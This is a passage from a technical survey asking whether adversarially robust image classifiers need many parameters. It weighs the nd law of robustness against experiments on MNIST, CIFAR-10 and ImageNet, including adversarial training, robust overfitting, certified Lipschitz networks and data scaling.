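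When there are far more dimensions than examples, a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training inputs. To separate them all with a given margin, it must put enough weight on the examples from the first environment, where $\theta = 1$, and this makes it depend on $\mu_s$. Wald and colleagues prove that for suitable signal strengths, every learning rule that separates the training data with a positive margin has a robust error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. In the same setting, a two-stage method that doesn't always fit all the training data gets a robust error as close to zero as desired. The classifiers have the same number of weights in both cases, so size alone can't explain the difference. A classifier that fits the data and ignores $\mu_s$ exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it from the training data.

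The theorem assumes weak signals, a dimension of at least order $n^2$, and usually a spurious signal stronger than the core one. It covers only linear classifiers, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy. Still, it shows that large margins on the training points can reduce this kind of robustness.

The main empirical reply, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), examined training without a reweighted loss, where Sagawa and colleagues had already found high worst-group error at every model size. Across several settings, it found that increasing model size generally did not harm worst-group performance. For pretrained models, larger size often helped, including on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. *AGRO* (2022) reports that on MultiNLI, larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy but did not change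 the gap between them.

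## Experiments with adversarial training: how size affects robust accuracy

Adversarial training is a better test of whether robustness requires a large model than ordinary training, because it optimises for robustness directly instead of enlarging margins only as a by-product. Nearly all the experiments below limit how much any single pixel value can change. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

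### The MNIST capacity experiment

Mądry and colleagues reported that adversarial training needs more capacity, and their clearest evidence came from MNIST. They started with a network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They then repeatedly doubled the size of every layer. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

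Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave every image the same label when trained against the multi-step attack. Bubeck and Sellke read from the plotted results that robust test accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million.

They compared these numbers with their law. MNIST has $n = 60{,}000$ training images, so an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives an $nd$ of roughly one to ten million, which overlaps the range where the networks became robust. They estimate that the classical rule of one parameter per equation would predict on the order of 10,000, which is much further off.

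Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the mismatches are large. They treat the error of a good ordinary model, a couple of percent on MNIST, as the noise level. But the number of parameters the law requires is proportional to $\sigma^2$, which is about 0.08 for binary labels with 2% noise. If we include this factor but still ignore constants, the prediction falls to between 70,000 and 700,000 parameters.

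The law also concerns Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$ in Euclidean distance, and a typical digit image has a Euclidean length of only about 9. No classifier could withstand every Euclidean perturbation of that size, so a network that passes the MNIST test may still have modest Euclidean margins. Bubeck and Sellke expect a version of the law to hold when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, but they haven't proved one.

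The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, but the experiment measured robust accuracy on test images. To connect the two, Bubeck and Sellke assume that low robust test error implies both low training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

The classical rule also fits the results better than the comparison suggests. With 5 by 5 filters, the three smallest networks have about 13,500, 52,500 and 207,000 parameters. If the jump in robust accuracy comes between the second and the third, that interval also contains $n = 60{,}000$, so the experiment can't distinguish a threshold near $n$ from a threshold near $nd$ with a low effective dimension.

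The collapse also doesn't rule out small robust networks. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports MNIST experiments with networks of nearly the same design and a modified form of adversarial training. One setting of the method differs from ordinary adversarial training only in leaving an image unperturbed if the network already misclassifies it. Under that setting, only the smallest network, with 1 and 2 filters and 32 units, collapsed. No network collapsed under the other settings. A network with 2 and 4 filters, the smallest size that Mądry and colleagues tried, can therefore avoid the collapse, though it may still be much less robust than a large one.

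MNIST also allows a simple defence, because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes most changes of up to 0.3. This step adds only a handful of parameters to a small, accurate network and should block many attacks, although an adversary could still flip the grey pixels along the edges of strokes. A size threshold measured on MNIST may therefore be a poor guide to the threshold for photographs.

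### Deeper and wider networks on photographs

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, using perturbations of up to 16/255. Robust accuracy rose steadily with depth, from 42.2% to 46.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 67.2%. The robust accuracies are higher than they would be under untargeted attacks, because the attack has to produce one randomly chosen wrong class rather than any wrong class. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, but the same change under ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks deep enough for ordinary training still underfit adversarial images.

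Training details mattered more than depth. Removing the clean images from the training mix raised the robust accuracy of the 152-layer network from 20.9% to 39.2%, about four times the gain from all the extra layers. Batch normalisation was the likely cause, because it relies on statistics from each batch, and clean and adversarial images have different statistics. A network that looks too small to be robust may therefore just be poorly trained.

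In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 28 to 46 layers and width factors of 10 to 20. These networks have more filters per layer than standard residual networks. For each size, the researchers trained two networks, kept the version that was most robust on held-out images, and tested it with two strong attacks. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% for the smallest network (36 million parameters) to 53.2% for the largest (roughly 260 million), and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.2%.

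This gain is larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.2 points for the smallest network, but it is small for a sevenfold increase in size. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, raised the smallest network's robust accuracy by 7.6 points. With these images, increasing network size still raised robust accuracy from 58.4% to 61.1%.

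The parameter counts in the sweep also cross $nd$, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10 if $d$ is the number of pixel values. At width factor 20, the 28-layer network is just below this threshold and the 34-layer network, with 186 million parameters, is above it. The larger network's robust accuracy was about one point higher, a much smaller increase than the jump on MNIST. Depth also mattered separately from parameter count. A 46-layer network had robust accuracy about one point higher than a wider 28-layer network with roughly the same number of parameters.

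### Where the parameters go

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained 125 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. Each network had three stages, each working at a lower image resolution than the one before, and the 125 networks covered every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks of layers per stage. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points.

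The five most robust networks all had a short last stage. The best one had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half as many parameters as the standard network, which had 5 blocks in each stage and came 45th. Making the last stage narrower worked as well as making it shorter, but removing it lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. *RobArch* (2023) describes a similar result for a 50-layer residual network with four stages, where the best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks.

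Huang and colleagues then scaled up a network whose last stage was narrow. This is a cleaner test of the effect of size because the network's proportions stay fixed.

| Parameters | $p/(nd)$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 0.007 | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.27 million | 0.03 | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.05 million | 0.11 | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.33 million | 0.25 | 87.7% | 55.3% |
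| 68.12 million | 0.44 | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from the first fourfold increase in parameters, and accuracy is almost flat beyond 17 million. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of about 40, an estimate Bubeck and Sellke quote for ImageNet, $nd$ would be 2 million, near the point where returns start to diminish. But clean accuracy also shows diminishing returns, so the pattern is weak evidence for the law of robustness.

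The robust accuracies in the table were measured with a 20-step attack, which is weaker than the attacks Gowal and colleagues used. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, a wide residual network scored 53.1% under the 20-step attack and 49.2% under AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses. We can therefore use the table to compare model sizes, but we can't compare its percentages with those from other experiments.

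They explain the harm from extra parameters through the Lipschitz constant. If each layer $j$ has width $h_j$ and independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$L \le \prod_j \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

which grows with width when $\sigma_j$ is fixed. But designers usually shrink the initial weights as layers widen. With $\sigma_j = 1/\sqrt{h}$ and equal widths, every factor is 2 and width drops out. The formula is also only an upper bound, and it describes random weights, so it doesn't conflict with the lower bound of Bubeck and Sellke. The measurements support the explanation better than the formula does: shrinking the last stage reduced how fast the trained network's output changed under attack.

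### Does size buy accuracy or stability?

Robust accuracy can rise because a network classifies more clean images correctly, or because more of its correct answers stay correct under attack. In the table above, the share that stay correct is 63% for both the smallest and the largest network, so the whole gain comes from clean accuracy. In the sweep by Gowal and colleagues, that share rose from 59.9% to 61.0%, and clean accuracy accounts for more than half of the gain. It accounts for about three quarters of the gain in Xie and Yuille's networks.

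The $nd$ theorems are about smoothness and margins. They don't predict that larger networks will classify more clean images correctly, which seems to be the main effect of size in these experiments.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied this distinction directly. They define perturbation stability as the share of inputs whose predicted label no allowed perturbation can change, whether or not the label is right. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the prediction is both correct and stable. They write the training loss as

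$$\ell(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le r}\big[\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \ell(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards stability. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the loss of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the experiments used TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities instead of increases in the loss.

In 34-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with its standard setting, $\lambda = 6$, clean accuracy rose from 76.3% at a width factor of 1 to 84.4% at 5 and 84.9% at 10. Stability fell over the same widths, from 69.3% to 68.3% and 67.3%. The net effect was that robust accuracy rose from 47.8% to 54.5%, then fell to 54.2%, a drop within the variation between runs.

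Earlier researchers had often tuned $\lambda$ on small networks and reused it on large ones. When Wu and colleagues retuned it for each width, the widest network did best.

| Width factor | Best $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At the best settings, all three networks have the same stability, and the wider ones are more accurate. Width can still affect stability, because a network can trade one for the other. For instance, the network of width 5 with $\lambda = 21$ has 79.3% clean accuracy and 74.2% stability, both higher than the narrow network's at $\lambda = 6$. Increasing the width from 5 to 10 brings almost no further improvement. The width-5 network with $\lambda = 12$ and the width-10 network with $\lambda = 21$ have almost identical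 accuracy and stability.

Sweeps with a fixed loss may therefore understate the benefit of size, though perhaps only modestly. Wu and colleagues developed a method that adjusts $\lambda$ automatically. With this method and extra unlabelled data, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 60.0% for a 28-layer network of width 10 and 61.8% for one of width 20, a gain of 1.8 points. Gowal and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points for the same change in width without retuning.

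Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the lower stability of wide networks. If a network has $H$ layers of width $m$ and its weights stay close to their starting values, the slope of its loss is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. They take this to mean that wider networks are more vulnerable, but the slope doesn't necessarily grow with width just because its upper limit does. However, they did measure steeper slopes in wider networks during training at a fixed $\lambda$.

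*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an average measure of robustness, width reduces robustness while a network is underparameterised and improves it once the network is overparameterised. The effect of depth depends on how large the random starting weights are. In the lazy regime, where weights barely move during training, depth improves robustness with LeCun initialisation and reduces it with He or NTK initialisation. These results are consistent with the law of Bubeck and Sellke, but an average measure can improve while the worst-case slope stays high.

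### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error can rise as adversarial training continues. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 43.2% shortly after they first reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust training error kept falling.

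On every dataset tested, robust test error reached a low point and then rose as training continued. It rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, continuing to train a published network raised it from 62.7% to 85.5%. Smoother learning rate schedules made the error curves smoother but did not prevent the increase. Weight penalties and data augmentation reduced the increase, but neither worked better than early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the lowest error on held-out data. In one test, 1,000 held-out images were enough to choose a version within 0.2 percentage points of the best.

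Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping alone could match nearly all of the improvements reported for newer training methods over the original method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, one of these newer methods, also depends on early stopping. In their reproduction, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when training ran to the end.

Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of many widths to see whether larger networks overfit more or less. The gap between the best and the final robust error remained large at every width. Final robust error followed a double descent curve, rising over a range of widths before falling again. But the best error reached during training kept falling as the networks grew. Although longer training and greater width both make a model more flexible in some sense, only longer training consistently did harm in these experiments.

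Wu and colleagues found that the late rise in error comes mainly from falling stability, not from worse accuracy on clean images. Similarly, in the $nd$ theorems, a network that is too small can fit its training labels only by giving up smoothness. But the resemblance is loose, because the theorems concern fitting noise and CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels. The theorems also give only a necessary condition, so they don't predict that a network with more than $nd$ parameters will stop overfitting.

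The theorems cover only training errors below the noise level, so they may not apply to a network whose training is stopped early. Bubeck and Sellke cite Rice and colleagues as confirming that early stopping can avoid the law's conclusion. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by robust error on held-out images and didn't compare training error with the noise level. Still, so few labels were wrong that the training error very probably stayed above the noise level.

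The law may therefore not explain the size sweeps. Gowal and colleagues stopped training every network early, and larger networks were still more robust. If training error stayed above the noise level, the law places no limit on those networks, so something else must explain the benefit of size. The obvious candidate is better accuracy on clean images.

Theory had also suggested that robust overfitting should get worse with size. The Rademacher complexity of a network class is larger when its loss is measured under attack, and earlier bounds on this increase grew with width and depth. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derived a bound that depends on neither, and reports experiments on real data in which the increase did not grow sharply with network size. This agrees with the finding that the best robust error keeps falling with width. The bound doesn't guarantee a small robust test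 error, since the ordinary complexity may already be large. Chu's companion bound on test error also shrinks with the number of examples only as $n^{-1/d}$, a factor that is above 0.99 for CIFAR-10.

### How small a robust network can be

If large networks are more robust, they may need the extra parameters to represent a robust classifier, or the extra parameters may only make such a classifier easier to find. A robust small network proves that its architecture can represent a robust classifier, however its weights were obtained. But if training a small network doesn't produce a robust classifier, the cause may be the training rather than the network's size.

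On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has succeeded with far fewer than $nd$ parameters. The 4.27-million-parameter network in Huang and colleagues' sweep was more robust than the standard wide residual network, which has about ten times as many parameters. They also modified a network designed by automated search, and the modified version has 2.53 million parameters. Under a strong 100-step attack, it correctly classified 50.9% of test images, compared with 50.4% for a wide residual network with 66 million parameters. The smaller network has about 50 parameters per training image, and its total is 1.6% of $nd$.

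Huang and colleagues trained these networks directly, so a network doesn't have to be large during training to reach this level of robustness. Removing many of the parameters in the last stage of the standard network improved its robustness. These results don't contradict the $nd$ theorems, because a network with about 50% robust test accuracy need not have fitted its training data robustly, let alone the noise in it.

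Pruning and distillation can show more clearly whether a small network lacks robustness because it cannot represent a robust classifier or because training fails to find one. Suppose we train a small network directly and obtain another with the same architecture by compressing a large robust network. If the compressed network is more robust, the small architecture could represent a better classifier than direct training found, and the large network was useful mainly for finding it. If both do equally badly, the small architecture may be the limit, though a better method could still produce a more robust network of that size.

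One result shows that pruning can preserve much of a network's robustness. In a comparison of methods trained with extra unlabelled data, Wu and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 57.1% under AutoAttack for HYDRA, Sehwag and co-authors' 2020 method for pruning robust networks. An unpruned network of the same 28-layer architecture scored 59.5%. The comparison doesn't include a network of the pruned size trained from scratch, so it can't show whether starting large was necessary.

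Distillation can't take a small network beyond what its architecture can represent, and the law's lower bound applies to distilled networks too. But training often seems to fall well short of what the architecture can represent. Xie and Yuille gained 18 points by removing clean images, and Wu and colleagues gained about 5.7 points for their widest network by raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 in the loss of Mądry and colleagues. Neither change made the network larger or smaller. A distilled network could therefore easily beat a directly trained one without having more capacity.

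Every CIFAR-10 network with a known size in these experiments has more parameters than there are training images. For example, Wu and colleagues' 34-layer network of width factor 1 has roughly half a million parameters, or about nine per image. The CIFAR-10 results therefore count against the idea that useful robust accuracy takes $nd$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of training images and $d$ is the number of pixel values per image, but they don't test whether it takes more than $n$. The MNIST experiments include networks with fewer than $n$ parameters, and the outcome there depended on the training method as well as on size.

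## The record of the largest robust models

### The prediction for ImageNet

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke also used their law to estimate that good robust classifiers for ImageNet would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had between $10^8$ and $10^9$, so the pair suggested that good ones might not exist yet simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

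The estimate is $nd$, where $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is their effective dimension. It uses $n = 1.4 \times 10^7$ and assumes that $d$ is about 2,000, a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly $2 \times 10^5$ values in each image. The paper also cites a published estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of about 40. With $d = 40$, $nd$ is only $5.6 \times 10^8$ parameters, and models of that size were already in use when the paper was written.

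The value of $n$ is debatable too. The figure of 14 million is for the full ImageNet collection, but researchers usually train robust classifiers on the standard 1,000-class subset, which has about 1.2 million images.

| Training images | $nd$ for $d = 40$ | $nd$ for $d = 2{,}000$ | $nd$ for all pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 48 million | 2.4 billion | 240 billion |
| 14 million | 560 million | 28 billion | 2.8 trillion |

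Bubeck and Sellke give a reason why a dimension of 40 may be too low. Isoperimetry depends on how widely the data spread as well as on the number of directions, and a sphere of radius $r < 1$ behaves as if it had $d/r^2$ dimensions. A 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.14 would therefore behave as if it had about 2,000 dimensions. They also say it's unclear how well the published estimates suit their theorem.

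By 2026, robust ImageNet classifiers had reached about 2 billion parameters (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, *LipNeXt*, 2026). That is well above the thresholds for $d = 40$, close to the threshold of 2.4 billion, and far below the threshold of 28 billion. The LipNeXt network provably withstands small perturbations on 41.2% of test images, so it is not a good robust classifier by most standards. This neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. If the threshold is 28 billion, nobody has tested it. If it is 48 million, poor results above it don't contradict the law, which gives only a necessary condition.

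### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The record for CIFAR-10 is more detailed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on size and data together. They adversarially trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images that generative models had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

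$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + E.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

Training compute is roughly proportional to $pn$, so the formula gives the best split of a fixed amount of compute between parameters ($p$) and examples ($n$). With realistic images, the best $p$ and $n$ both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With the least realistic images, the best $p$ grows faster, as compute to the power 0.73, because extra images of that quality add little.

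By this analysis, the previous record holder was too large for its compute budget. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. A 79-million-parameter network could train on about 3.4 times as many examples with the same compute, and it reached 71.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that training a network of half the optimal size to the same loss takes only about 10% more compute. Size and data can therefore substitute for each other to a considerable extent, which would be surprising if robustness had a sharp size threshold in this range.

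Their best network reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, still name this as the best result on CIFAR-10 under attack. RobustBench lists four training methods applied to the same 28-layer network, which has about 36 million parameters, with robust accuracies between 59.5% and 60.0%. The record network is about ten times larger and was also trained on far more distinct images, so the 14-point gain can't be attributed to size alone.

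The record network trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million distinct synthetic images. Judging by the sizes of related models, it has roughly 365 million parameters, or about 1.2 per distinct image and fewer than one per sample. Even if CIFAR-10 had only 10 effective dimensions, $nd$ would be 3 billion, about eight times the network's parameter count.

It also had little chance to interpolate. One training image in eight came from the real CIFAR-10 training set, so the network saw each real image over a thousand times and may have memorised them. But it saw each synthetic image only once or twice on average. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, still reached 71.7%. The $nd$ theorems therefore probably don't apply to the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, which became robust by learning from more examples than they could easily memorise.

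More training data also seems to increase the share of a network's correct answers that stay correct under attack. In the size sweeps on the original CIFAR-10 images, this share stayed at about 60% as networks grew. It is 79% for the record network and 77% for the one with 79 million parameters.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfectly realistic images. To see why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. If people would correctly classify every image the network got right, average human accuracy would be about 90.5%. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the misclassified images as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%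 and the human estimate is 96.5%.

Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark, so no increase in size can remove it. Removing the rest by scaling would take far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their best run took a little over $10^{21}$. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates the curve across nine orders of magnitude, and the agreement between the 90% plateau and estimated human performance may be partly luck.

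### Certified networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of an adversarially trained network is unknown, and a stronger attack may lower the network's measured robustness. Certified networks avoid both problems. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network has Lipschitz constant $L \le 1$, and the difference between two of its class scores changes at a rate of at most $\sqrt2$. If the score for the correct class exceeds all others by more than $\sqrt2\,r$, no perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ can change the label. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. For the common radius of $36/255 \approx 0.14$, the difference in scores must exceed about 0.2.

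This makes certified networks a closer test of the law, which relates Lipschitz constant, size and training error for Euclidean distance. With $L$ fixed, one can increase $p$ and see whether training error falls, and the result doesn't depend on how good an attack is.

Rescaling the scores changes $L$, so fixing $L$ at 1 means little by itself. The constraint matters because large score gaps lower the loss, and a 1-Lipschitz network can produce them only by keeping its boundary far from the data. Designers control how large the gaps must be through the temperature, a number that divides the scores inside the loss. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ has the same effect as multiplying $L$ by $1/\tau$. In their experiments, a network trained with $L = 32$ was much more accurate than one trained with $L = 1$. Networks with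 the same nominal $L$ can therefore be under quite different constraints, so it is better to compare their certified radii.

LipNeXt is the largest family of such networks. Its layers multiply image features by orthogonal matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them. They also shift some features by one position to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. LipNeXt does not use attention, which generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks of several widths on 400 ImageNet classes and certified their robustness at radius 1. The parameter counts below are calculated from the widths.

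| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, $r = 1$ | Share of correct answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% | 57% |
| 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% | 56% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 57% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |

Each doubling adds between 1.6 and 2 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. But nearly all the gain comes from better clean accuracy, as in the experiments with adversarial training. The share of correct answers that can be certified hardly changes over a sixteenfold increase in size. Depth helps less consistently. At a fixed width, certified accuracy rises from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, but 128 layers bring no further gain.

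On all 1,000 classes, enlarging LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised its certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1 and from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius $36/255$. BRONet, an earlier certified network with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% at the smaller radius, and 40.7% when it trained on additional synthetic images. The architectures differ, but the extra images closed most of the gap at that radius between BRONet and the larger LipNeXt, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

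When LipNeXt grew from 64 to 256 million parameters on the original CIFAR-10 training set, its certified accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.2% at radius $36/255$ but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at radius $108/255$. As Hu and colleagues scaled the model up further, certified accuracy fell while clean accuracy kept improving, which they attribute to robust overfitting on a small dataset. When they added synthetic images, doubling the size from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii tested. So extra parameters can reduce robust accuracy when data are scarce but improve it when there are more examples.

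These gains from size probably have little to do with the $nd$ law, because the certified radii are so small. The number of parameters that the law requires shrinks with the square of the margin, measured as a share of the input's length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and we subtract the average colour, an ImageNet picture of 150,000 values has a length of about 100, so radius 1 is about 1% of it. For 1.2 million images, the requirement is then about

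$$nd \times 0.01^2 \approx 18 \text{ million}$$

parameters, ignoring constants and the noise level. (The resolution drops out, because $d$ and the squared length grow together.) Every LipNeXt network has more than that. The same reasoning applies to the original prediction of $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$, which assumes margins comparable to the length of the image. Present benchmarks ask for far less.

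Certificates also have a practical weakness because their guarantees are proved for real numbers, which computers round. Brau and colleagues describe a verification study that found exploitable errors in an earlier certification program. They add that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, its guarantee depends on the numerics of the whole training process. Rounding is a reason to take the percentages less literally, but it probably doesn't change the trend with size.

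### Did smaller certified networks lack capacity?

Hu and colleagues report that certified networks often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100. Most had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. If such networks can't fit their training data with $L = 1$, that would look like the trade-off between size and smoothness that the law describes.

But some of the earlier networks were large. One with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of test images on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at radius $36/255$. LipNeXt certified 32.0% with 64 million parameters, so the older network's lower score clearly wasn't due to a lack of parameters.

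Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested capacity directly by training two 1-Lipschitz networks, one convolutional and one fully connected with eight layers, to fit CIFAR-10 as robustly as possible. They removed data augmentation, chose a loss that favours large score gaps and trained for 3,000 passes through the data. Both networks fitted the training set robustly, and the fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on it even at radius 1, seven times the usual radius. Both did much worse on test images at every radius.

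Networks of ordinary size can therefore fit CIFAR-10 robustly if they train for long enough, and the apparent underfitting of earlier networks may have come from augmentation, short training or the loss function. Hu and colleagues report no training accuracy for LipNeXt, so we can't tell whether its larger versions do better because they fit more of the training set. Prach and Lampert limit their conclusion to the amount of data now available, and expect larger models to help once training sets grow by a few orders of magnitude.

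Because few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, the experiment doesn't show how many parameters a robust fit to noisy labels would take.

### How much data robust generalisation needs

If capacity isn't the limit, the number of training examples may be. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or model family. In their Gaussian setting, as Prach and Lampert summarise it, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data.

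Prach and Lampert give a more extreme example, built much like the grid of Li and colleagues. The labels follow an arbitrary rule, and the only easy clue to them is so small that an attack can erase it. With 50,000 examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep any learning method's average robust accuracy below 51%, however large its model.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components leaves about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on what remains classifies about 85% of test images correctly. A network trained on just the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, classifies 39% correctly. That part of an image has a length of about 0.2, so an adversary who can change the image by a distance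 of up to 0.14 can erase most of it.

The first 16 components, by contrast, hold 72% of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network can fit the training images robustly from them alone, with 97% certified training accuracy. But even an ordinary network classifies only about 43% of test images correctly from these components. When Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 components and the weak ones but removed those in between, ordinary training reached 86% test accuracy and robust training only 35%. Robust networks can't use the weak components, and although they can easily memorise the training images from the strongest components, they generalise poorly from them.

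They also found that, with compute held constant, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius $36/255$. Extra compute alone helped much less. Quadrupling the size of LipNeXt added 2 points at the same radius on the same dataset, or about 1 point per doubling. The comparison is rough, since LipNeXt started from a higher accuracy, where further gains are harder. Even so, adding data seems to improve certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably more than adding parameters.

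### Thirty-six published vision models

However, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that robustness rose more with model size than with the amount of training data. It compared 36 published vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. On average, this rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters, but only 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in data.

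Larger models also tended to be trained on more data (correlation 0.59). Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both factors together, and the effects became 12.5 points for size and 0.5 for data. This adjusts for the amount of data but not for its quality, the architecture or the training method, all of which differed between models.

Factors other than size matter a lot. The fitted line for size predicts an attack success rate of about 30% for Swinv2-L, which has 198 million parameters, but its actual rate was 16.8%. That difference is as large as the average effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. The largest DINOv2 model, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models of similar size did almost as well but trained on about 155 times as many images. Counting images ignores how carefully they were selected, so the small coefficient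 for data may mostly reflect differences in quality.

Comparisons within one family are more informative. The four DINOv2 models share a training set and range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust. Size probably helps here, though the 13 points don't measure its causal effect.

These results concern a different kind of robustness from the $nd$ theorems. The attacks changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the image, altered objects, added blur and noise, or replaced photographs with artistic renderings. They did not limit the size of the change or search for the most damaging change for each model. A model can pass such tests by recognising objects under unusual conditions and still fail against a tiny optimised perturbation. This difference may be why size matters more here than in the certified experiments, where a network must stop using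 the weak directions in the data.

Training can replace size even for this kind of robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a network of 26 million parameters, for three passes through a training set in which half the images had geometric masks. The fine-tuned network came closer to human accuracy on masked images than much larger models did. The improvement carried over to masks of new shapes but not to masks with new colours.

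### Language-model classifiers

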